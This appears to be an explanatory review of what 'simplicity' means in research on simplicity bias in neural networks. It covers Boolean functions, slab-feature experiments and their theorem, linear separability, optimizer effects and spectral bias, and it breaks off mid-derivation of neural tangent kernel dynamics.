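# What "simplicity" means in studies of simplicity bias in neural networks

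## What a claim of simplicity bias says

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler functions or features when several fit the training data. Researchers use the idea to explain why very large networks predict well on new data, contrary to what classical statistics would suggest. They also use it to explain why networks so often rely on shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph, that stop working when conditions change. Both explanations depend on what "simpler" means, which varies from study to study.

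### Weights, training and the functions that fit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear operation, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer gives the prediction. Even a toy network with seven inputs and two middle layers of 40 units has about 2,000 weights.

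The values of a network's weights determine the function it computes from inputs to outputs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function it produces. Many settings produce the same function. For example, doubling every weight into a ReLU unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

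Training begins from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions on the training examples are from the correct labels. Gradient descent calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the changes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Large networks trained this way routinely end up predicting every training label correctly, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*

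A perfect score on the training set leaves the outputs everywhere else undecided. The extent of that freedom is easiest to count when the inputs are strings of bits. A Boolean function, in the definition that opens the textbook by O'Donnell (2021), takes a string of n bits and returns a single bit; a voting rule for two candidates is one example. A truth table lists the output for every possible input. Three bits allow eight inputs, so if one fixes their order from 000 to 111, eight output bits specify the whole function, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Two of them make a useful contrast:

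| Input | Number of ones | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Parity returns 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1, and majority returns 1 when at least two are. The parity column, read from top to bottom, is the string 01101001, and the majority column is 00010111.

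Suppose the training set holds only two examples, 000 with label 0 and 111 with label 1. Altogether, 2⁶ = 64 functions fit both examples. They include parity and majority, which disagree on all six remaining inputs, and 00001111, which copies the first bit. The numbers grow very fast with the length of the string. Seven bits give 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions, and Mingard and colleagues count about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit a training set containing half of the inputs.

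A learner that picked one of these fitting functions uniformly at random would do no better than a coin toss on the other half of the inputs, because for every fitting function that returns 1 on a given unseen input, another is identical except that it returns 0 there. Trained networks often do far better than this, even though they can also learn functions that predict badly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) starts from a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and others, in which standard image networks fitted randomly generated labels almost perfectly. The same networks predicted new images well when trained on the true labels. Something in the architecture or the training procedure must therefore favour some fitting functions over others. A learner "prefers" a function only in the sense that, over repeated runs, it returns that function more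 often than others that fit equally well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this kind of preference as a way of breaking ties and distinguish it from regularization, in which the learner accepts more errors on the training data in exchange for lower complexity. Work on simplicity bias does not always make this distinction. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model the learner as minimizing the bits needed to describe the function plus the bits needed to encode the training labels given that function. Such a learner can prefer a crude rule when examples are few and switch to a more complex, more accurate rule as examples accumulate. Evidence that a learner trades fit for simplicity in this way is not necessarily evidence that it prefers the simpler of two functions that fit equally well.

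### Object, measure and stage

A preference among functions that fit the training data could favour any property. Calling it a simplicity bias adds a further claim, which needs to specify what object is simple, by what measure, and at what stage, whether before, during or after training.

The object may be a feature, a property of the input that can be used to predict the label. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses a formal version in which a feature is any function from the input to a single number. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is a feature that works on nearly every picture but fails on polar bears. Shape could predict the label almost perfectly, but using it takes a more complicated classifier. For three-bit strings, the first bit and the parity of all three bits are both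 features. A claim about features concerns which properties of the input the network's output depends on.

The object may also be the whole function, which for bit strings means the entire truth table. Other work locates simplicity in the weights, for example in their overall size, or in the internal representations, which are the numbers that the middle layers compute. Such measures can differ between networks that compute the same function, because many settings of the weights produce the same function. For example, doubling some weights and halving others can change the overall size of the weights without changing the function. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this objection against many popular measures and argue for measuring the function directly. Finally, the object may be the training path, the succession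 of functions that the network computes on its way from random weights to the finished model. Claims about the training path concern the order in which these functions appear.

The second slot, the measure, determines which of two objects counts as simpler, and intuition is a poor guide to it. For example, two functions of three bits, parity ("the number of ones is odd") and majority ("at least two bits are 1"), are about equally simple when measured by the length of their English descriptions. But parity is more complex when measured by sensitivity to small changes, because flipping any bit reverses it, whereas flipping a bit reverses majority only when the bits are split two to one and the flipped bit was one of the two that matched.

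Naming a measure may still leave a claim of simplicity ambiguous. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that description length depends on the encoding, since a hypothesis that is short in one code can be long in another. Counting parameters has the same problem. The family of sine curves sin(αx) has only one adjustable parameter, α, yet for any n there are n points on the line that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way, according to the sign of the curve. A study that reports "low complexity" therefore has to state the code or parametrization along with the measure.

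Experiments also differ in the stage at which they examine the network. Some never train it. They draw the weights at random many times and record which functions come up, and the resulting probabilities form the prior over functions. Others follow the network during training, and others examine only the finished model. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) also separates research on the parameter-function map from research on learning dynamics. The same measure can appear at more than one stage. "Spectral bias" refers to the earlier learning of low frequencies during training, while *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measures frequency in networks with random weights. A result at one stage may not hold at the next, because training may preserve, distort or erase the random network's bias (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026, *Do Deep Networks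 Forget Initialization?*).

Two of the best-known claims in the field fill the slots quite differently.

- Shah and colleagues claim that a trained network relies on the feature whose classes a decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) can separate with the fewest linear pieces.
- Valle Pérez and colleagues claim that when one draws the weights at random, the functions that come up most often are those whose lists of outputs have low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure based on compression.

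The first claim is about a feature whose simplicity is measured in linear pieces, in a network at the end of training, while the second is about a whole function whose simplicity is measured by compressibility, in an untrained network. Either could be true if the other were false. A bias toward compressible truth tables at random weights does not determine which of two equally predictive features a network will use after training with SGD. Even so, Marty and colleagues cite the two papers side by side as evidence of one simplicity bias "exhibited in the training" of deep networks, though the experiments behind the second claim sampled random weights. Definitions of the bias differ in the same way. Marty and colleagues define it as a tendency of learning algorithms such as SGD, while *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines it as a tendency to prefer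 simple functions "even before training".

### Six notions of simplicity

Most of the measures in the literature belong to one of six families.

- **Linear separability:** a feature is simple if a straight boundary, or one with few linear pieces, separates the classes.
- **Low frequency:** a function is simple if its output oscillates slowly as the input moves.
- **Low rank or few directions:** a network is simple if its matrices use few directions appreciably, or if its output depends on a low-dimensional projection of the input, the definition in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).
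- **Low sensitivity:** a function is simple if small changes to the input, such as flipping one bit, seldom change the output.
- **Short description length:** a function is simple if few bits suffice to specify it in a stated language or code.
- **Earliness:** a feature or component of the target is simple if the network learns it soon in training.

If "simple" means "learned early", then the claim that networks learn simple things first is true by definition. It is testable only if researchers identify the simple components beforehand by an independent measure, such as frequency. Paren's paper uses a related concept, availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature. It distinguishes this from predictivity, the share of examples on which the feature gives the right label. Like earliness, availability depends on the model, so a feature that one architecture extracts easily may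 be hard for another.

### Disagreement over the definition

Researchers have acknowledged the problem for years. In 2020 Shah and colleagues wrote that the precise notion of simplicity "remains vague", and built data sets in which they could define it exactly by counting linear pieces, which is hard to do outside toy data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* argues more broadly that earlier measures, including the linearity of decision boundaries and the projection of inputs onto few dimensions, rely on carefully controlled data sets, and it proposes a measure based on frequency. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues still wrote that a broadly applicable, quantitative measure "remains elusive", and proposed another, based on the degree of polynomials fitted to the network's outputs.

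Two papers from 2026 say that the field has no common definition of simplicity, and they draw different lessons from this. Paren states that "there is no consensus on the definition of 'simple'" and lists definitions that include the number of linear pieces, low frequency, dependence on a low-dimensional projection and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs). Other definitions on the list are harder to group, such as whether a smaller model could learn the feature, and how easily a linear classifier can read the feature off an untrained network. In an appendix, Das and colleagues write of "several inequivalent notions of simplicity", such as frequency, sensitivity, the number of linear regions into which a ReLU network divides its input space, and a geometric measure of how much the learned function varies. Both lists include frequency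 and the number of linear pieces or regions, and Das and colleagues discuss compression-based measures under a separate heading.

Paren holds that the lack of consensus does little practical harm, because all the measures correspond in some way to the information needed to describe a function and so are likely to be highly correlated outside "carefully constructed functions". If that is right, researchers can choose a measure mostly for convenience and use results from one to support conclusions about another. Das and colleagues agree that the notions share a theme, in that practical networks compute functions much simpler than the most complex ones their architecture allows, but they hold that the notions are not identical. If the differences matter in practice, a result about frequency needs a separate argument before it can be extended to description length or linear separability.

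Both positions could be correct. Measures can have different definitions and still rise and fall together on the functions that networks tend to learn. Valle Pérez and colleagues reported something in between, measures that correlate but differ in which regularities they capture. Paren's exception is a large one for this field. Many of the central experiments use constructed functions, such as the slab-shaped features of Shah and colleagues and the noisy parities on which Paren trains networks, so much of the evidence comes from the cases where the measures are most likely to disagree. Because a general correlation cannot decide between the positions in those cases, deciding requires two functions that fit the same training data and that two measures rank in opposite orders. Whichever function the network learns is then compatible with a bias under one measure and counts against a bias under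 the other.

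## Linear separability and the number of linear pieces

Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them, meaning that some weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, is positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. Majority of three bits is linearly separable because x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 is positive exactly when at least two bits are 1. Parity of three bits is not linearly separable. It alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 as the number of ones goes from 0 to 3, so a rule based on that number needs three cut-offs.

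Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that reaches the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. When the feature is a single number, each cut-off counts as one piece. A linear feature needs one piece, and a k-slab, whose two classes alternate over k separated intervals, needs k − 1.

The definition applies to one feature at a time, so it does not measure the complexity of a function that combines several. It also counts some unreliable features as simple. For example, if a single cut-off on a feature is 95% accurate and no other rule based on that feature does better, the feature needs only one piece.

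### Slab data and the shuffle test

In the synthetic data, each example is a list of 50 numbers, one per feature. Positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 on the linear feature, and negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1. Examples on a 5-slab feature fall into five intervals of equal width, and the label alternates from one interval to the next. The main data set has one linear feature and 49 independent 5-slabs, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Another has one 5-slab, 49 7-slabs, and no linear feature. Shah and colleagues then rotated the data at random, so that no feature lined up with a single input of the network.

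To test whether a trained network uses a feature, the researchers shuffled it by replacing its value in each test example with one drawn from the whole data set regardless of label. They left the other features alone. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network's predictions depended entirely on the shuffled feature. If neither the predictions nor the raw scores behind them change, the output does not depend on that feature. The test covers only the output, so a middle layer might still compute the feature.

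Shah and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, which measures how well the outputs rank positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, AUC fell to about 0.5 when they shuffled the linear feature but stayed at 1.00 when they shuffled all the 5-slabs at once. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the linear feature when there were 249 slab features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy from the slabs, so neither capacity nor sample size had kept them from using the slabs.

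The pattern also held without a linear feature. Networks trained on one 5-slab and many 7-slabs used the 5-slab and ignored the 7-slabs. When every feature was a 5-slab, networks that started from different random weights came to rely on different ones, as one would expect if the number of linear pieces determines which feature a network uses and all the features tie. Changing the activation function, adding dropout (switching off random units during training) or scaling the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 did not change how much networks relied on the linear feature.

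In a harder test, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. They placed 10% of the examples in a band around zero on the linear feature, where its value does not indicate the label. A single cut-off gets half of those right by chance, so the linear feature can give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other 49 features, all 7-slabs, still predicts the label perfectly. Even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each network, all six networks reached only 94% to 95% accuracy on test data, and accuracy fell to about 50% when the linear feature was shuffled.

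Of the 40,000 training examples in this experiment, about 4,000 lie in the uninformative band, and a single cut-off mislabels about 2,000 of those. The networks still reached training accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the 2,000 exceptions separately, with a boundary that bends around individual points. Six cut-offs on one 7-slab would have classified every example correctly. The preference for simple features therefore probably produced a much more complicated function than this alternative.

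The result is hard to reconcile with the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which enough data should make a learner switch to the more reliable feature. A rough count suggests that an ideal compressor would have switched here. Under the linear rule, each label in the band takes one bit to encode, or about 4,000 bits in all, while five additional cut-offs should take a few hundred bits at most. Marty and colleagues did find that networks followed the path of an optimal compressor on their own semi-synthetic benchmark, so the account may need a code in which slabs take many more bits for a network than this count assumes.

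### The theorem on linear and 3-slab data

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the linear feature, using a stripped-down data set. The first coordinate, x₁, equals the label y, which is 1 or −1. The second, x₂, is a 3-slab reduced to three points: it is 0 for negative examples, and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. All the other coordinates are random noise. Listing the three cases shows how each coordinate relates to the label:

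| Share of examples | y | x₁ | x₂ | x₁·y | x₂·y | x₂²·y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

x₂, y and their product x₂·y all average zero, so the covariance and linear correlation between x₂ and y are zero. Yet x₂ determines the label completely, because x₂² is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. Even a single cut-off at x₂ = 0.5 classifies 75% of the examples correctly.

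The network in the theorem has k hidden ReLU units. Their output weights are fixed at 1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the input weights, which start very small. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where f(x) is the network's output. Its slope is constant while y·f(x) is below 1, so as long as this holds for every example, all examples get equal weight in the gradient.

Consider one hidden unit with weights w₁ and w₂ on the two informative coordinates, and output weight v. Let s be the overall size of its weights on the noise coordinates, η the step size, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Each step adds about ηv/2 to w₁. The average change in w₂ is

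(ηv/4) · [Φ((w₁ + w₂)/s) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/s)].

The two terms are the probabilities that the unit is active on positive examples with x₂ = 1 and with x₂ = −1. These two groups pull w₂ in opposite directions, and their effects cancel if w₂ is zero and nearly cancel if it is tiny. So the zero correlation in the table becomes a nearly zero gradient for w₂, while w₁ grows steadily from the first step.

After t steps, w₁ is about tηv/2, and y·f(x) is about tη/4 on every example. The theorem describes the network just before t reaches 4/η, when y·f(x) would reach 1. By then the test error is already close to zero, w₁ is about 2/√k in size, and w₂ is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of input coordinates.

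The proof covers a constant number of steps, during which the loss is still positive on every training example, so the theorem is also a claim about early training, although Shah and colleagues present it as a description of the final classifier. With the hinge loss, the distinction may matter little, because the gradient vanishes soon afterwards. The logistic loss, which is more common in classification, never reaches zero, and the theorem does not establish that the network would keep ignoring x₂ under much longer training. Using x₂ could move the boundary farther from the examples. On the two informative coordinates, the straight boundary is at a distance of 1 from every example, while a boundary with two pieces could keep a distance of about 1.12.

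### What else could explain the choice

The slab experiments show which feature wins. Whether it wins because it needs fewer linear pieces is harder to establish, since the features differ in other ways too. The recipe in Shah and colleagues' appendix is detailed enough to calculate several of them:

| Property | Linear | 5-slab | 7-slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces needed | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Width of each interval | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
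| Gap between neighbouring intervals | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the feature | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Input directions needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three features depend on a single direction of the input, so a preference for low rank cannot explain which one the network uses. The gap between the classes cannot explain it either. But the linear feature has the advantage on every other measure. It varies more, it correlates with the label, and a function of it changes sign once across the range where a 5-slab function changes sign four times, which gives it a lower function frequency. The theorem's argument also implies that the network will learn the linear feature sooner.

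The comparison between 5-slabs and 7-slabs is cleaner because neither correlates with the label and their variances are practically the same. Shah and colleagues also set the proportions within each slab feature so that positive and negative examples have equal variance, which means that even the square of the feature is uncorrelated with the label. The networks still preferred the 5-slab, which could be due to its fewer pieces or its lower frequency. These two properties rise together because the intervals within a feature are equally wide. Separating them would require unevenly spaced slabs, for example a feature with two cut-offs very close together and another with four cut-offs spread far apart. The first is simpler by number of pieces, but the second could be simpler by a measure of frequency. The experiments include no such pair.

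Another experiment by Shah and colleagues bears on whether the linear feature wins because the network learns it first. They took a network that had already solved the task using 7-slabs, replaced a slab it did not use with a linear feature, and continued training. The network kept using slabs but came to rely on the linear feature as well. When they first mixed the trained weights with random ones, with the random weights making up at least half of the mix, the network ended up relying on the linear feature alone. The outcome therefore depends partly on where training starts, as it would if the order of learning mattered. But the order of learning can't fully explain the result, because the network came to rely on the linear feature even after it had learned to use slabs.

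In the paper's best-known experiment, each image stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect.

Shah and colleagues write that the digit block "corresponds" to the linear feature and the photograph block to the slabs, but this is an analogy. They report no simplicity measure for either half, such as how well a linear classifier does on it or how many linear pieces it needs. The halves also differ in predictive value, at least for the networks tested. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy using only the photographs. The experiment is good evidence that networks can ignore a useful part of an image, but weak evidence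 about linear pieces in particular, because digits and photographs also differ in contrast, background and variety.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same images and reports networks that do use the photographs. It finds them by treating the top-ranked directions of a spectral decomposition as the network's most important features. Ordinary training therefore causes the neglect of the photographs, and other solutions that use them can be found.

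### Linearly separable tasks that networks fail to learn

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) showed in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* that convolutional networks learn some linearly separable tasks more easily than others, so the number of linear pieces does not determine what these networks learn easily. They built small grey images by adding a fixed pattern to random noise for one class and subtracting it for the other. The noise had no component along the pattern, so one flat boundary separates the classes perfectly whatever the pattern is. They varied the pattern, using waves of different spatial frequencies and orientations, and trained a network on 10,000 images for each pattern.

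Logistic regression, a linear method, classified new images perfectly for every pattern, while the convolutional networks did so only for some. With strong noise, even DenseNet, a very large image network, generalized for just a few patterns, although it fitted nearly 100% of the training images every time. With weaker noise, the differences in accuracy shrank, but training still took much longer for some patterns than for others.

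Function frequency does not explain these differences either. The spatial frequency of a pattern is a property of the image, whereas function frequency describes how the output changes as the image moves through input space. In each of these tasks, a correct function needs to change only once, along the direction of the pattern.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues traced much of the effect to pooling layers, which shrink an image by averaging neighbouring values and keeping only some of the results. Pooling makes patterns of different spatial frequencies overlap, so noise from one can obscure the signal from another. It can also slow training even when no information is lost, because the averaging weakens some patterns, leaving their signal with little influence on the training loss compared with the noise. When they removed the pooling layers, accuracy rose overall and became much more even across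 patterns.

For each architecture, they also ranked all the directions in which it can separate images, from easiest to hardest, and called these the neural anisotropy directions. They could estimate the ranking from networks with random weights by measuring how strongly the output responds to small changes of the input in each direction. Test accuracy fell steadily from the easiest direction to the hardest. The order differed between architectures, and in some it did not run from low to high spatial frequency. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) adds that these tasks have the same order of difficulty for linear approximations of the networks around their initial weights, even though the full networks perform better on them.

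A test on real photographs bears most directly on Shah and colleagues' claim. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added a faint signal to each CIFAR-10 training image that indicated its class, which made the training set linearly separable. If networks always relied on the feature with the fewest linear pieces, they would use the signal and ignore the picture. A ResNet-18 network did this when the signal lay along one of its easiest directions, and its accuracy on unmarked test images was very low. When the signal lay along one of the hardest directions, the network learned to recognize the pictures almost as well as if the signal had not been there, even though using the signal required the same number of linear pieces in both cases.

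The number of linear pieces therefore doesn't fully determine how simple a boundary is for a convolutional network. An invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation, doesn't change the number of pieces, yet rotating CIFAR-10 so that easy and hard directions changed places considerably lowered the accuracy of several networks. Shah and colleagues may have avoided this problem by using a random rotation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks perform about equally well on most tasks in randomly chosen directions, and under those conditions the number of pieces is more likely to determine the outcome.

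### Whether the optimizer matters

The theorem on the 3-slab depends on a gradient that is close to zero, so a training method less sensitive to gradient size might behave differently. Adam, a common alternative to SGD, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Without averaging over past steps, Adam moves every weight by the same amount at each step and the gradient determines only the direction, so a tiny but consistent gradient moves its weight as fast as a large one.

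In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that the choice of optimizer can change the shape of the boundary. Their data resemble the linear and 3-slab data with each point blurred into a round cloud. One negative cluster lies on the left, and two positive clusters lie on the right, one above the other. The best possible boundary is close to two straight pieces that meet at an angle. In a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent turns every unit towards the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a straight line. A simplified version of Adam turns some units diagonally upwards and others diagonally downwards, so the boundary bends. The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss with a constant slope, but simulations with 5,000 examples and the usual loss gave similar boundaries.

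The gain in accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in the three settings they report. Accuracy on data like the training data is therefore a poor guide to which kind of boundary a network has learned. To measure the difference on images, Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with a coloured patch in the corner that indicated the class, and checked how often each network's predictions matched those of a linear classifier. The predictions matched on 95.5% of test images for the network trained with SGD and 84% for the one trained with Adam. When the patch colours were swapped at test time, the SGD network classified 66.6% of images correctly and the Adam network 86%.

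Shah and colleagues had found no such advantage. Their networks trained with Adam relied on the linear feature as completely as those trained with SGD, with an AUC of 0.497 after shuffling. Two of the differences between the datasets could explain the conflicting results.

- **Rotation:** Vasudeva and colleagues' theory places each feature on its own input coordinate, so Adam can boost the weights of the slab-like one separately. Shah and colleagues' random rotation spreads all the features over all the coordinates. The linear feature then dominates the gradient of nearly every weight, and rescaling the weights one by one no longer singles out a slab.
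- **Type of slab:** In a 3-slab, the square of the feature correlates with the label, and this gives a small slab weight a consistent push away from zero. The 5-slabs and 7-slabs have no such correlation, so Adam has much less of a signal to amplify.

Neither explanation has a direct test behind it. Training with Adam on unrotated slabs would be an easy way to check the first.

Vasudeva and colleagues also repeated the experiment with digits and photographs, but made the digit match the label only 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst-off group of test images, in practice those where the digit and photograph don't match, was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. They then retrained only the last layer of each network, using data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on the worst-off group rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. The SGD network had evidently learned a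 good deal about the photographs that its output did not use. A network that relies completely on one feature, as measured by the shuffle test, may therefore still have learned the others.

### Data that no straight boundary separates

Shah and colleagues' theorem and most of the proofs that followed it concern data that a straight boundary can separate. For data with no such boundary, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) define simplicity differently in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They call a network simple if a small set of hidden units governs its behaviour and these units point in only a few directions, however many units the network has. This definition concerns the weights and is closer to low rank than to counting linear pieces.

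Tsoy and Konstantinov study networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. At first the output is close to zero, and the units barely affect one another. Each unit grows at a rate that depends on how well its activation agrees with the labels, on average over the training examples. Because growth is exponential, the units that point in the best directions soon become much larger than the others. They prove that a network of any width then behaves like a small one with a single unit for each of the best directions. This holds for almost any data set, but only until the weights reach a moderate size.

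To follow training to the end, they use data with an XOR pattern, named after the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative examples around (0, 1) and (0, −1). By symmetry, no direction in the plane correlates linearly with the label. Each coordinate on its own is a 3-slab, so the two are equally simple by the number of linear pieces.

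Here the hidden units align with four directions, one for each cluster, and the network uses both coordinates. In effect, it compares the sizes of x₁ and x₂, and its boundary is a pair of crossing lines. It could not have used one coordinate alone, because these networks have no bias terms and can only place a threshold at zero. In a simulation with 4,096 hidden units, nearly all of them aligned with the four directions, and the few exceptions had small weights.

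According to the theory, the bias grows stronger late in training, as the four directions come to outweigh everything else the network has learned. The proof depends on an assumption about how a network with four units behaves in the long run. Tsoy and Konstantinov support this assumption with simulations and a partial argument but do not prove it.

They looked for the same effect in a ten-class version of the digit and photograph images, in which each digit always appeared with the same kind of photograph during training. At intervals, they fitted a new linear classifier to the features in the network's last layer to recognize the photographs, using images in which the digits were random. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. With a mild penalty to keep the classifier's weights small, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage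 points between the 64th and the 256th pass through the training data. Without the penalty it did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. The network still contained the information about the photographs, but the features for the digits had grown much larger in scale.

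## Low frequency of the learned function

Function frequency, unlike the number of linear pieces, rises when cut-offs lie closer together. To see how to measure it, take a function of one number z between 0 and 1. A wave of frequency k, sin(2πkz), completes k cycles over this interval. Fourier analysis writes the function as a sum of such waves, shifted sideways where necessary, and the amplitudes show how much of each frequency the function contains. For example, compare a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1, falls to −1 and returns to 0 with a step that equals 1 on the first half of the interval and −1 on the second half:

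| Frequency k | Amplitude in the zigzag | Amplitude in the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| General rule (odd k) | 0.81/k² | 1.27/k |

The step and the zigzag both go through one cycle, but the step contains more high-frequency waves because it jumps where the zigzag only has corners. With several inputs, each wave has a direction as well as a frequency. For functions of bits, parities replace the waves.

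Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues introduced the term "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019) for the tendency to fit the low-frequency part of a target function before the high-frequency part. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) notes that Xu, Zhang and Xiao independently described the same effect as the "frequency principle".

### Sine waves and noisy digits

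Rahaman and colleagues first proved how quickly the amplitudes shrink with frequency in any ReLU network, trained or not. The network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each, and these pieces meet without jumps. With d inputs, the amplitudes shrink like 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction as the frequency k grows. In a few special directions, at right angles to the faces between regions, they can shrink as slowly as 1/k². With one input, both rates are 1/k², which matches the zigzag in the table. With two inputs, tripling the frequency divides the amplitude by 27 in almost every direction, but by as little as 9 in the special ones.

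These rates apply in the limit of very high frequencies. The constant in front of them can be as large as the number of regions times the steepest slope, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The theorem therefore does not rule out a large network expressing a frequency of 50, and it does not imply that networks learn frequencies in any particular order. To connect the theorem with training, Rahaman and colleagues argue that the size of the weights limits the steepest slope, and that training increases the weights only gradually.

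Their main experiment tests the order directly. They trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. Every 100 steps, they divided the amplitude of each frequency in the network's output by its amplitude in the target. On average over 10 runs, the network fitted the lower frequencies first. In a second version, the amplitudes in the target rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. Missing the highest-frequency wave then added 100 times as much squared error as missing the lowest-frequency wave, but the network still fitted the lowest-frequency wave first.

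The second version rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that networks reduce the largest errors first. Coarse sampling can't explain the order either, since even the fastest wave had four points per cycle. Rahaman and colleagues trained with Adam on all the data at once, so the effect occurs without random batches or plain gradient descent. They also found that the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. This is consistent with their proposed mechanism, but a steeper function needs larger weights whatever causes the delay.

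A function of images has too many inputs for direct Fourier analysis, so on MNIST the researchers added noise of known frequency to the labels. They gave two classes of digits the target values 0 and 1 and added a multiple of sin(k‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm of the image's pixel values. Then they measured the error on new images with clean labels. Low-frequency noise caused a lasting increase in this error. With high-frequency noise, the error dipped early in training and rose later, and its lowest value hardly depended on the strength of the noise.

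The lasting damage from low-frequency noise is weak evidence by itself, because such noise shifts the labels of similar images in the same direction, which would mislead almost any learner. The timing of the dip in error is more informative, and a follow-up experiment explains it. Rahaman and colleagues replaced the waves with patterns over the training images, computed from a Gaussian kernel, that range from smooth to rapidly varying. The network had fitted the clean labels by about step 200, when the error was lowest, and fitted the rapidly varying part of the noise only afterwards.

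### Why high frequencies take longer

The standard explanation concerns very wide networks. Suppose training minimizes half the sum of squared errors, and let r(x) be the error at input x, the output f(x) minus the target. Gradient descent in very small steps moves the weights against the sum of r(x′)∇f(x′) over all training inputs x′, where ∇f(x′) lists how much the output at x′ responds to each weight. By the chain rule, the error at x then changes at the rate

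dr(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, x′) r(x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x. K generally changes during training, but in the limit of infinite width each weight moves so little that K stays fixed.

Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, works through the case of inputs spread evenly around a circle. Random initial weights favour no direction, so K depends only on the angle between two inputs. Averaging a wave against such a kernel returns the same wave multiplied by a constant, λ_k. Each wave in the error therefore evolves independently of the others, and its amplitude a_k follows da_k/dt = −λ_k a_k, which gives

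a_k(t) = a_k(0) · exp(−λ_k t).

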